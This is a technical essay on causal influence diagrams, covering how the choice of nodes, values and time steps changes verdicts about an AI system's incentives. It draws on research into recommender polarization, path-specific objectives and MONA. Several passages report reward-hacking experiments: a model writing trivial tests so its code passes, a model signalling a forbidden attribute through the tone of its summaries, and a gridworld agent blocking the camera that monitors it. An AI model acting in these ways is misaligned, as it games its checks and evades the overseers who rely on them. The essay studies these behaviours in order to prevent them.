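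With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user the posts that user already preferred. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

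A rough calculation shows why this strategy increases total clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side by 1.1 (an invented figure). Showing the strong-left user one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the chance of a click is 0.1 instead of 0.4. But it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44, so the system gains clicks overall if it can show at least eight left-wing posts afterwards. This is why it polarizes users early in the episode.

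The simpler comparison policy, which settled on the most successful source, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly converged on the polarizing strategy even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. A small advantage seems to have been enough to produce that result. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the simpler policy's later clicks may also have resulted from polarization. About three of its ten random recommendations would have come from the opposing side.

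In the simulation, the system's state consisted of six counts, which recorded how many posts it had recommended from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on. The state had no variable for the user's interests, yet the system learned a policy that worked by changing them. An analyst therefore can't get an adequate list of nodes by copying the variables the engineers gave the system.

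The simulation can't show that real recommendations polarize people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built that effect in. They based it loosely on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, and they say they greatly simplified it. Nothing else in the simulation could change a user's interests. The effect didn't apply to the centrist, so the system held back with that user because it had no way to change that user's interests. The centrist is a useful comparison, but their definition requires comparing the system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't change anyone's interests, and they didn't train one.

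### Splitting the state into delicate and robust parts

A diagram that includes the user's interests can still hide the problem if they share a node with everything else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the environment into two nodes. The "delicate" node (Z) contains the parts that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a user's political beliefs. The "robust" node (S) contains the parts the system may influence in pursuit of its goals.

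With a single node for the state, the test finds an incentive to influence the state, but almost any useful system has that incentive. Once the node is split into a robust part S and a delicate part Z, the test can find separate incentives on each, and the designer can try to remove only the one on Z. Leaving Z out of the reward function isn't enough if Z later affects S, because the system can still increase its reward through the path A → Z → S → R.

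Farquhar and colleagues therefore change what the system maximizes. Their path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on reward except those that pass through Z. In the nested notation used earlier, the system picks the action a that maximizes

U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action. This is the reward that would follow from a if the delicate part developed as it would have done under the default. In the diagram for this objective, no path leads from the action to Z, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

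In Farquhar and colleagues' first example, a system has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the system can push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the system takes the long path.

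If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the system takes the short path. The objective removes the system's reason to move the person but still lets it respond to where the person is. A designer could not express this with one node for the whole environment, because blocking every path through that node would also remove the system's reason to walk to the ice cream.

Here the designer could have penalized pushing. The approach is meant for cases where nobody can write down a suitable penalty, such as a recommender's influence on its users' preferences. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They classed users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty (how often they came back) as robust. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked came back more often.

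The path-specific objective made preferences drift more slowly than ordinary training did, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on changes in loyalty. But preferences still drifted, even when recommendations were random, because seeing a topic made users more interested in it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove that a real system has this property.

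The method is also hard to apply. When an action's effects span more than one time step, experiments alone can't determine how much of the effect passes through the delicate part, so engineers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to choose the default behavior and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it.

Above all, designers have to decide where to split the state. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision and admit that in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality". They class loyalty as robust, which is sensible if users come back because the recommendations are good, but not if they come back out of compulsion. Proxies are also a problem. If a designer protects political beliefs but classes the list of accounts a user follows as robust, the system still has an incentive to steer that list, and the user's beliefs may change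 along with it.

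## Whether incentives survive a change of granularity

In the published cases, researchers found out only afterwards that a different choice of nodes would have changed the result. The graphical tests make some of these changes predictable. A coarse diagram can give a false positive, where it admits an incentive that the detailed diagram rules out, or a miss, where it rules out an incentive that the detailed diagram admits. Misses are more dangerous because these tests give a guarantee only when they rule an incentive out.

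Nobody seems to have published general results on how merging and omitting nodes affect all four incentives. But much can be derived in a few steps from the single-decision tests that Everitt and colleagues proved.

### Merging nodes

Suppose an analyst merges some chance nodes without changing the decision node or the utility nodes, and without creating a cycle. The result is a cluster diagram.

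Control incentives are the easiest case. The test for a control incentive on X is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Merging nodes can shorten such a path but can't break it, so if the detailed diagram has a path through X, the merged diagram has one through the node that now contains X. Merging therefore never causes the test to miss a control incentive.

Merging variables can cause a false positive by joining a path into one variable to a path out of another. In the earlier example, posts affected only taste in entertainment, and clicks depended only on political views. Merging the two into "opinion" hid this independence and also makes the diagram admit a control incentive on opinion. Carey restates the incentive tests for sets of variables, and his version also rules out a control incentive on taste and views taken together. The false positive therefore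 comes from drawing them as one node. It disappears if the merged node records both values and the analyst fills in the functions, because clicks still depend only on the part that posts can't change.

The other three tests also depend on which observations are requisite. Merging causes no misses for these either, as long as no merged node mixes observations with variables that the agent can't see. The argument goes as follows:

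- Anand and colleagues proved that if a cluster diagram d-separates two nodes, the detailed diagram d-separates all their members. So if the merged diagram rules out value of information for an unobserved node, the detailed diagram rules it out for each member.
- For a merged node made up of observations, the merged test asks whether the whole group is informative about utility, given the other observations. The detailed test asks this about a single member, given the other observations and the rest of the group. By a general property of d-separation, if the whole group is uninformative, each member remains uninformative once one knows the others.
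- The minimal reduction of the merged diagram therefore deletes an arrow into the decision only if the detailed reduction deletes every arrow it stands for. Any path that a response incentive or value of control needs is still there.

If an analyst merges a variable upstream of the decision with one downstream of it, the merged node is downstream, so the analyst can no longer assess the upstream variable's value of information.

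If a node is split under the same conditions, an incentive that the coarse diagram rules out on the node is also ruled out on each of its parts. An incentive that the coarse diagram admits on the node may be absent from some or all of the parts.

### Mixing what the agent sees with what it doesn't

A small example shows why the condition about observations matters. A machine has a fault (T) half the time. An alarm (S) is right 80 per cent of the time, a sensor (Q) is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. An AI system sees the alarm but not the sensor. It reports (D) whether there is a fault, and its utility (U) is 1 if the report is correct and 0 otherwise. The fault has arrows to the alarm, the sensor and the utility.

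| What the system sees | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The alarm | 0.8 |
| The alarm and the sensor | 0.9 |
| The fault itself | 1 |

When the two instruments disagree, the sensor is right about 69 per cent of the time, so the system should follow it. The sensor's value of information is therefore 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

Suppose an analyst merges the fault and the alarm into one node, "fault status", which records both. The new diagram has no cycle and is a legitimate cluster diagram, but the system now appears to see the fault, just as the recommender appeared to see the user's true opinion after a similar merge. Its best expected utility is 1, which the sensor cannot raise. The graphical test gives the same result, because the sensor's only open path to the utility ran through the fault, which now counts as known. The merged diagram therefore omits an incentive with a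 value of 0.1.

If the system also sees the sensor, the same merge hides two more incentives. The best policy follows the sensor, so the sensor has a response incentive. It also has value of control, because making it perfectly accurate would raise the system's expected utility from 0.9 to 1. In the merged diagram the sensor is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction deletes its arrow to the decision and both incentives disappear.

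This problem does not affect the control incentive test, because the test uses the full diagram and ignores which observations are requisite. An analyst who cares only about what a system might manipulate can therefore merge variables more freely than one who also wants to know what information the system has an incentive to obtain.

The earlier remedy of disallowing policies that the real system couldn't follow would restore the correct value of 0.1. But that restriction is part of the filled-in model and can't be expressed with arrows, so someone who has only the graph should keep the two nodes separate.

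### Omitting nodes

If the analyst omits the fault instead of merging it, the only remaining path from the alarm to the utility runs through the decision. The test then wrongly classifies the alarm as useless, although seeing it is worth 0.3. Removing the user's original opinions from the recommender diagram caused the same error for the same reason.

The diagram without the fault also does not show the response incentive on the alarm or the alarm's value of control. The value of control is 0.2, because an alarm that always matched the fault would raise expected utility from 0.8 to 1.

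If the agent doesn't observe a chance node and the node has only one outgoing arrow, the analyst can safely delete it and draw arrows from its parents to its child. The deleted node's noise becomes part of the child's noise, and no other variable shares it. In the grade predictor, education affects only the grade, so the analyst can replace high school → education → grade with high school → grade without changing any verdict about the remaining nodes. A node with several outgoing arrows is also safe to omit if its parents determine its value exactly, because it then has no noise for its children to share.

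An analyst who deletes a node between the decision and the utility has to draw new arrows to reconnect its neighbours. Otherwise, the deletion breaks directed paths, which can remove control incentives on other nodes.

An observation is harder to omit, because leaving it out changes what the modeled agent knows. Suppose the analyst omits the alarm, and the sensor's true value is 0.1. If the analyst draws an arrow from the fault to the decision instead, the modeled agent sees the fault itself and the sensor's calculated value drops to 0, whereas leaving out the arrow means the agent sees nothing and the value rises to 0.4.

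### Incentives that cancel or duplicate each other

These results are about which incentives a graph allows. Once the analyst specifies the functions, merging variables can remove a control incentive that the original variables actually have.

Suppose a recommender shows either a provocative post (D = 1) or a neutral one (D = 0). A provocative post both excites and annoys the user, so excitement (X₁) and annoyance (X₂) both equal D. The utility is

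U = X₁ − X₂ + 0.1D.

The best choice is the provocative post, which gives a utility of 0.1. Testing for control incentives means keeping that choice and setting one or both variables to the values they would have had after a neutral post.

| Variable set to its value after a neutral post | Utility |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Excitement | −0.9 |
| Annoyance | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.1 |

Excitement and annoyance each have a control incentive, but the pair does not. If the analyst merges them into a "mood" node that records both values, the graph still allows a control incentive on mood, but the filled-in model doesn't have one.

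Both verdicts are correct because they answer different questions. The system gains nothing from its overall effect on mood, but an overseer who worries specifically about overexcited users needs the detailed verdict, especially if the system might later find a post that excites people without annoying them. The definition of a control incentive is also broad enough to include the system's effect on annoyance, which lowers the system's utility, because the definition requires only that expected utility would differ.

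Splitting a node can hide an incentive too. Suppose a system can send a user a reminder by both email and phone, and either is enough to bring the user back. The user would still return if one message failed to arrive, but not if both did. There is therefore a control incentive on the pair of messages but not on either one alone. An overseer who tested the nodes one at a time would miss this incentive, so it helps to also test groups of variables that might substitute for each other.

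Cancellation affects only control incentives. Their definition replaces a variable's value with the value that another decision would have produced, and two such replacements can offset each other. With value of information and value of control, the agent makes the best use of what it can see or control. An agent that would gain from seeing or controlling one variable can therefore gain at least as much from the pair, since it can leave the other variable alone. Similarly, a policy that responds to one variable also responds to the pair. Duplication, however, affects these other concepts too. If two gauges always agree, losing one doesn't hurt the agent's performance, but losing both may hurt it a great deal.

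### Describing an observation with fewer values

An analyst can also keep all the nodes but give them fewer values. If a node is an observation, this can lower its value of information but not raise it, because an agent with the fine reading can always convert it to the coarse one and act on that instead (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*).

Let the matrix K₂ give the probability of each fine reading in each state of the world. The matrix for the coarse reading is then K₁ = ΛK₂, where Λ gives the probability of each coarse reading for each fine one, and K₁ is called a garbling of K₂. David Blackwell proved that K₂ is at least as useful as K₁ for every utility function and every distribution over states if and only if K₁ is a garbling of K₂. Poh and Horvitz's theorem about variables that screen off others gives the same ordering from the graph,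 since the fine reading screens off the coarse one from the utility.

The system's best expected utility is 0.9 if it sees both the alarm and the sensor. If it sees only the number of warnings, it can't tell which instrument to believe when they disagree, and its best expected utility falls to 0.85. It is right in 72 of every 74 cases when there are zero or two warnings, and half the time when there is one. The value of the readings therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.35.

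This result assumes a single decision-maker, because extra information can hurt a player in a game. It also applies only to the observation that the analyst coarsens. Making the alarm less informative lowers its value but can make the sensor more valuable, as happened when the alarm disappeared altogether.

Coarsening the state of the world is a different operation, and it can create value of information where there was none. This story is invented, but its probabilities come from an example by Rauh and colleagues. A system can clean a machine's filter or replace its pipe, and it gets a utility of 1 if the repair works.

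| State of the machine | Probability | Chance that a sensor beeps | Action that earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 3/8 | 0 | None |
| Clogged filter | 3/8 | 2/3 | Clean the filter |
| Cracked pipe | 1/4 | 1 | Replace the pipe |

Without the sensor, the best choice is to clean the filter, which has an expected utility of 0.375. The sensor's value of information is zero, because cleaning is still best when it is silent, and when it beeps, a clogged filter and a cracked pipe are equally likely.

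Suppose the analyst groups the first two states as "pipe intact" and averages within the group. In the resulting model, the sensor beeps a third of the time when the pipe is intact, and cleaning the filter works half the time. The best policy in this model is to replace the pipe after a beep and clean the filter otherwise. Its expected utility in the model is 0.5, which makes the sensor worth 0.125. In reality, that policy still earns only 0.375.

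Averaging obscures that a beep from a machine with an intact pipe always means a clogged filter. The coarse version of the sensor never carries more mutual information about the machine, yet it looks more useful. An analyst therefore can't assume that simplifying the model of what a sensor measures will lower the sensor's value.

### Controlling a variable with fewer values

Value of control raises the same difficulty as total cholesterol, because someone has to decide what setting a coarse value means. Suppose a pump is off, which earns 0. Running it at medium speed would earn 10, and running it fast would earn −2. A system that could set the exact speed would choose medium, so the value of control is 10. With only two values, "off" and "running", the answer depends on who picks the speed:

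- If the system picks the speed, control is worth 10.
- If a coin toss picks it, control is worth 4.
- If "running" always means fast, the system would leave the pump off and control would be worth nothing.

This ambiguity disappears when every way of producing a coarse value has the same effect. As with observations, coarsening can then lower the value of control but cannot raise it, because an agent that can set the fine value can do anything that an agent with coarse control can do.

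Some coarse interventions may not correspond to any change at the finer level. Beckers and colleagues use the ideal gas law as an example, asking what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. A diagram with a separate node for each of these variables lets the analyst calculate the value of controlling temperature alone, even though there may be no rearrangement of the molecules that achieves it.

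The definition of value of control lets the agent replace the rule that determines a variable, as well as fix the variable at one value. Everitt and colleagues (2019) note that fixing a value can never be worth more than replacing the rule. In the alarm example, fixing the alarm at one value would reduce the system's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.5, while redesigning the alarm to match the fault would raise expected utility to 1. Tests of a coarse model often cover only fixed values, as in Schooltink and Zennaro's definition of consistency, so an analyst interested in value of control should also check the rules that the agent might install.

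Coarsening a variable does not affect a control incentive if the discarded detail makes no difference to anything downstream. Otherwise the incentive can disappear. Suppose a provocative post moves a user's opinion from 30 to 45 on a 100-point scale of extremity, and the chance of a click is the user's score divided by 100. If the system showed that post but the user stayed at 30, expected clicks would fall from 0.45 to 0.30, so there is a control incentive on opinion. An analyst who records only whether the score is above 50 will see no change in opinion. If the analyst draws the arrows from this data, the diagram will have an arrow from posts to clicks but none from posts to opinion, and the graphical test will miss the incentive. Keeping the original arrows avoids this error, because the test does not depend on how many values a variable has.

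### How much error a verdict can tolerate

Coarse and detailed models rarely agree exactly, so it helps to know how much an error in expected utility can change each conclusion about incentives. Suppose every policy in the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse model and vice versa, and the expected utilities of matched policies differ by at most ε. Then the best expected utilities in the two models differ by at most ε, because the counterpart of either model's best policy has an expected utility within ε of that policy's.

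Value of information is the difference between two such maxima, one with the observation and one without. If the matching holds in both cases, then

|value of information in the detailed model − value in the coarse model| ≤ 2ε.

Suppose a coarse model gives the sensor a value of information of 0.1. If ε is 0.02, the true value is between 0.06 and 0.14, so the system would benefit from seeing the sensor. If ε is 0.05, the true value could be zero. The same bound applies to value of control if the analyst can also match the interventions.

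The bound applies only if every policy in the merged model has a counterpart in the detailed model. When the analyst merged the fault with the alarm, the policy of reporting the fault correctly every time had no such counterpart, so the bound doesn't apply, however accurate the merged model is for the policies the system can actually follow.

Response incentives and control incentives have no comparable bound because they depend on which policies are optimal, which a tiny error can change. Suppose responding to an observation raises the agent's expected utility by 0.001 in the detailed model and by nothing in the coarse one. Every optimal policy in the detailed model responds to the observation, but some optimal policy in the coarse model ignores it, so the response incentive disappears.

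A control incentive can be large in a fine-grained model and absent from a coarse version of it. Suppose neutral posts earn 0.5 expected clicks whatever the user's mood. Provocative posts agitate the user, and they earn 0.505 expected clicks from an agitated user and none from a calm one. The best policy is to show provocative posts, and if the user somehow stayed calm, expected clicks would fall from 0.505 to zero. Now suppose a coarse model estimates that provocative posts earn 0.495 clicks from an agitated user. Its expected utility for each policy is off by at most 0.01, but neutral posts are now the best choice. Mood doesn't affect clicks on neutral posts, so the coarse model has no control incentive on mood.

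An analyst can remedy this by testing for incentives under every policy within 2ε of the best in the coarse model, not just the optimal ones. The counterpart of the detailed model's best policy always falls within that range. Here, provocative posts fall only 0.005 short of neutral ones, well within the 0.02 margin, and testing that policy shows that the system depends on the user's mood.

### Diagrams with several decisions

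*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) contains the closest thing to a published theorem on granularity and incentives. Its result covers value of information when one agent makes several decisions and the diagram is soluble. A diagram is soluble if the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. This always holds if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done.

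Their main tool is the influence-diagram homomorphism, a map from the nodes of one diagram to the nodes of another. When several nodes map to the same one, the second diagram is a coarser version of the first. The map must meet four conditions:

- Chance nodes map to chance nodes, decisions to decisions, and utilities to utilities.
- If an arrow joins two nodes in the first diagram, an arrow joins their images in the second, unless both have the same image.
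- If an arrow runs from a node to a decision in the second diagram, then every node that maps to the former has an arrow to every decision that maps to the latter.
- Two decisions can map to the same decision only if an arrow joins them.

The third condition rules out merging the fault with the alarm, because the fault has no arrow to the decision. The fourth prevents a merged decision from coordinating choices in ways the separate decisions couldn't.

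A merged chance node or decision records the values of all its members, and a merged utility is the sum of its members. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that policies in the detailed and coarse models then match one to one, with identical results, so ε in the error bound is zero. They also prove that if a variable has positive value of information in a model of the detailed diagram, the node that contains it has positive value of information in the corresponding model of the coarse diagram. So if the coarse diagram rules out value of information for a node, the detailed diagram rules it out for every variable in that node. This extends the result about merging to diagrams with several decisions.

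The theorem also covers deletion, because the second diagram can contain nodes to which nothing maps. A diagram with a node and its arrows deleted maps into the full diagram, so if the smaller diagram admits value of information for a variable, the full one does too. This kind of deletion can therefore cause misses but not false positives, the reverse of careful merging. Deleting the fault from the machine example caused a miss.

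Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the theorem to show that an existing graphical test is complete for soluble diagrams. This is difficult because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose an agent is rewarded for matching a random bit, which it can observe at both its first and its second decision. It can match the bit at the second decision alone, so observing it at the first adds nothing. To show that the first observation can still be valuable in some model of the same graph, the proof gives the later decision a separate task, designed so that the agent's answer reveals what it chose at the first decision. Such a model is easier to build when the paths that carry information don't share nodes, so the proof copies the shared nodes, builds the model on the enlarged diagram, and uses a homomorphism to carry the result back to the original.

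They leave value of control, control incentives and response incentives for future work. Carey later took a different approach to control and response incentives when there are several decisions. His example shows that an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. An agent opens a lock by choosing two digits, both of which must be 9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

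Carey shows how to rule out an incentive at one decision regardless of how the agent makes its other decisions. The analyst turns every other decision into a chance node and applies the single-decision test. For control incentives, this test is again a search for directed paths, so merging other nodes still doesn't cause it to miss an incentive. The method assumes that all the decisions serve the same total utility, which was not true of the actor and critic.

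A literature search found no later theorem on when a coarse filled-in model has the same control incentives as a detailed one, though it may have missed recent work. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof covers one particular case, the actor-critic system. Carey warns that conclusions about control incentives can be sensitive to modeling assumptions and calls for more research on this.

It follows from the definition that an incentive survives coarsening if the coarse model reproduces the expected utility of every policy, and also the expected utility when X takes the value that a different decision would have given it. The second part is hard to check by experiment because it combines the results of two different decisions in a single situation, and Carey notes that data can't always settle such questions even in principle.

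The last row of the table below describes filled-in models, and the other rows describe what the graph admits. "Reconnect" means drawing arrows from the omitted node's parents to its children.

| Change to the diagram | Control incentive | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge nodes, keeping observed and unobserved ones apart | False positives only | False positives only | False positives only | False positives only |
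| Merge an observed node with an unobserved one | False positives only | Misses possible | Misses possible | Misses possible |
| Split a node into parts that are all observed or all unobserved | Can remove false positives | Can remove false positives | Can remove false positives | Can remove false positives |
| Omit an unobserved node with one outgoing arrow, and reconnect | No change for other nodes | No change for other nodes | No change for other nodes | No change for other nodes |
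| Omit an unobserved common cause, and reconnect | No change for other nodes | Misses possible | Misses possible | Misses possible |
| Give a variable fewer values | No change if the lost detail affects nothing downstream; otherwise unreliable | Can only fall for a coarsened observation; can rise if the state is coarser | Can appear or vanish | Can only fall if each coarse value has a single effect; otherwise ambiguous |

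## How time steps and horizon change the verdict

Besides deciding which nodes to merge, split or omit, the modeler of a system that acts repeatedly must choose how many time steps to draw, how long each one lasts, and how many count towards the reward for a given decision.

### Why one node for opinion is not enough

A recommender's posts depend on a user's opinions and also change them, so a single node for opinion would create a cycle. Deleting either arrow between opinion and the decision would remove the cycle, but the diagram would then wrongly omit either the recommender's response to opinions or its influence on them.

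The modeler therefore splits opinion into two nodes, one for opinion before the post (O₁) and one for opinion after it (O₂). O₁ informs the decision (D), which affects O₂. Any incentive on opinion is then specific to a decision and a time. The system can't have a control incentive on O₁, which was settled before it acted, but it may have one on O₂.

### A recommender with two steps

Suppose a system chooses the first post a user sees, and a fixed rule chooses the second. If the first post is neutral, the user clicks on each post with probability 0.5. If the first post is provocative, the user clicks on it with probability only 0.3, but it changes the user's opinions in a way that raises the probability of a click on the second post to 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

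A one-step diagram contains only the first post and the first click. The neutral post is better, with 0.5 expected clicks against 0.3 for the provocative one, and no later opinion lies on a path to utility. A two-step diagram adds the path from the first post through the user's later opinion, O₂, to the second click. The provocative post now yields 1.2 expected clicks in total and the neutral one 1.0. The provocative post's total would fall to 0.8 if O₂ stayed as the neutral post would have left it, so there is a control incentive on O₂.

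Designers often give later rewards less weight. If later clicks have weight w, the neutral post yields a total reward of 0.5 + 0.5w and the provocative one yields 0.3 + 0.9w, so the system shows the provocative post when w is above 0.5. Below that threshold it shows the neutral post, but the control incentive remains. At w = 0.25, for example, the neutral post yields 0.625, but it would yield 0.725 if the user's opinion took the value that the provocative post would have produced. The incentive disappears only when w is zero. An overseer needs to know the threshold as well as the graph, because raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the system's behavior without changing any arrows.

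The number of steps in the diagram is a separate choice from the number of steps that training rewards:

| Steps drawn | Steps rewarded | Result for later opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No incentive, but the diagram hides the effect on opinion |
| Two | One | No incentive, and the diagram shows the effect as a side effect |
| Two | Two | The diagram admits a control incentive |
| One | Two | The system has an incentive that the diagram misses |

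In the second row, the second click is still in the diagram, but as a chance node instead of a utility node. The last row is the dangerous one, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows. The recommender there polarized users early to get more clicks later, and a one-step diagram would have missed that strategy. The diagram should cover at least as many steps as the reward does, and preferably more, since harm can continue after the rewards stop.

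### Rewarding one step on purpose

The method in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") puts a system in the second row to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its immediate reward plus the expected sum of its later rewards. MONA instead trains it to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

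rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the overseer has to make it without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

The paper compares two causal influence diagrams. Both contain a chain from action aᵢ to the state it produces, sᵢ, and on to later states. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility for aᵢ. In the diagram for MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for that action are. Theorem 3.1 states the consequence:

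- An ordinary agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive on sᵢ, on every later state, and on the present and later rewards.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof applies the graphical test. The diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning has a directed path from aᵢ through each later state to that state's reward. In the MONA diagram, the only paths to utility run through sᵢ. The diagrams allow the incentives that the theorem lists but don't guarantee them, while the MONA diagram rules out incentives on later states in every model.

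The theorem leaves an incentive on approval itself, so a MONA agent can still gain by making a bad action look good. It also assumes no arrow from later states to approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before deciding whether to approve, a path runs from the action through later states to approval, and the incentive on those states returns.

This happened in an experiment with loan applications. A language model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions. When approval was then based on the decision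 a frozen model made after reading the summary, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though its own training was still myopic.

Approval can depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. The safest option in *MONA* is for overseers to ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A prediction market is riskier, because traders might predict that a summary will lead to a high score without mentioning that the summary contains a hidden hint.

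Interviewing David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) argues in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that the danger arises when an overseer only partly understands what the system would do. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve of the steps that prepare for it, and one who sees how the system would get it will object. But an overseer who foresees the reward but not how the system would get it may approve. Lindner accepts this, but expects it to be uncommon when a person decides what to approve by imagining what will happen.

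### Tests that are too easy

In the main language model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a solution, and another copy of the model rated whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote the solution, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the code passed, with a small penalty for length. The reward did not explicitly include whether the tests covered the whole problem. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated training ten times with each method.

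After about 500 training steps, the system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. On one list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA system sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the systems had not written.

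The length penalty was 0.002 per character, so the system gained only 0.016 by leaving out the eight characters needed to sort the list. Once the tests were easy enough, no loss offset this gain.

Removing the incentive to write easy tests doesn't create an incentive to write good ones. Filan asks why the MONA system didn't write easy tests anyway, since easy tests can also be correct. Lindner thinks the model rating the tests probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers did not try a reward for correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can prevent this kind of hacking when approval is at least slightly informative.

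### How the horizon changed the camera experiment

The second experiment varied how far ahead the agent planned. The agent, on a 4 × 4 grid, had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, but the agent received a reward of 1 for every box it pushed in. It could earn more by using a box to block the camera's view and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Each move reduced the reward by 0.01, and an episode lasted at most 50 moves.

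To produce the approval, the researchers trained a policy that pushed in only one box, then calculated how much reward it would go on to earn from each position. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because that policy would still have pushed in only one box. The researchers also added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked one move ahead behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where doing so brought reward soonest. With noisy approval, a very short horizon often left the agent unable to do the task, while a long one led to hacking. Lindner put the workable range between these at very roughly 5 to 15 moves. In a version of the game where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

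But a longer horizon doesn't always increase the total reward. *MONA* describes a choice between two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. One that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path.

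Intermediate horizons also complicate the incentive analysis. An agent with a two-step horizon cares about its reward at the second step, which depends on what it will do then. Its choice at the second step will take the third step's reward into account, so rewards beyond the horizon can indirectly affect the first choice. Theorem 3.1 therefore applies straightforwardly only to the one-step version.

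Independent follow-ups seem scarce. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examines whether approval from a trained model works as well as idealized approval. The trained model's approval was its predicted probability of intended behavior minus its predicted probability of hacking. The first two rows below come from data the original researchers released, and the last is from the best run with learned approval.

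| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with idealized approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent usually failed to do the task at all. Heath used 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. Longer training might have produced competent behavior or brought the hacking back.

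### How long a step should be

According to *MONA*, a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that could affect what it does next. One turn of a conversation is a natural example. *MONA* recommends making steps as large as designers can accurately evaluate, while keeping them safely below the size at which the system could do unacceptable harm in a single step.

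Lindner suggests, for instance, stopping a research agent after an hour to judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He also recommends studying what harm a system could do in a given time and testing how well overseers can evaluate work of that length. He says the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA because it rewards one response at a time.

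Very short steps have drawbacks too. In a discussion of the researchers' post about *MONA*, one commenter advises against evaluating a computer-using agent's every click and suggests that a step could cover about 100 such actions. Short steps can also prevent the system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize.

At the other extreme, treating a whole episode as one step removes the protection. If writing the tests and writing the solution are a single action, its immediate reward is the total for both. MONA then maximizes the same quantity as ordinary reinforcement learning, and writing easy tests again increases the reward. The two-step recommender also loses the protection if the designer treats both posts as one step, because a provocative start yields a total reward of 1.2 and a neutral start yields 1.0.

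Theorem 3.1 remains true in these cases, but it no longer helps, because it rules out incentives on states after the step, and the tests and the change in opinion now occur within the step. Two systems can therefore have the same one-step diagram even though one sets up its own reward and the other can't. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know what happens between the start and end of a step.

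### One decision per action, or one choice of policy

Theorem 3.1 treats each action as a separate decision. The alternative is a single decision node for the policy, with an arrow to every action. Everything those actions affect is then downstream of one decision, including states that are already fixed when a later action is chosen.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use a game in which this choice reverses the result. An agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

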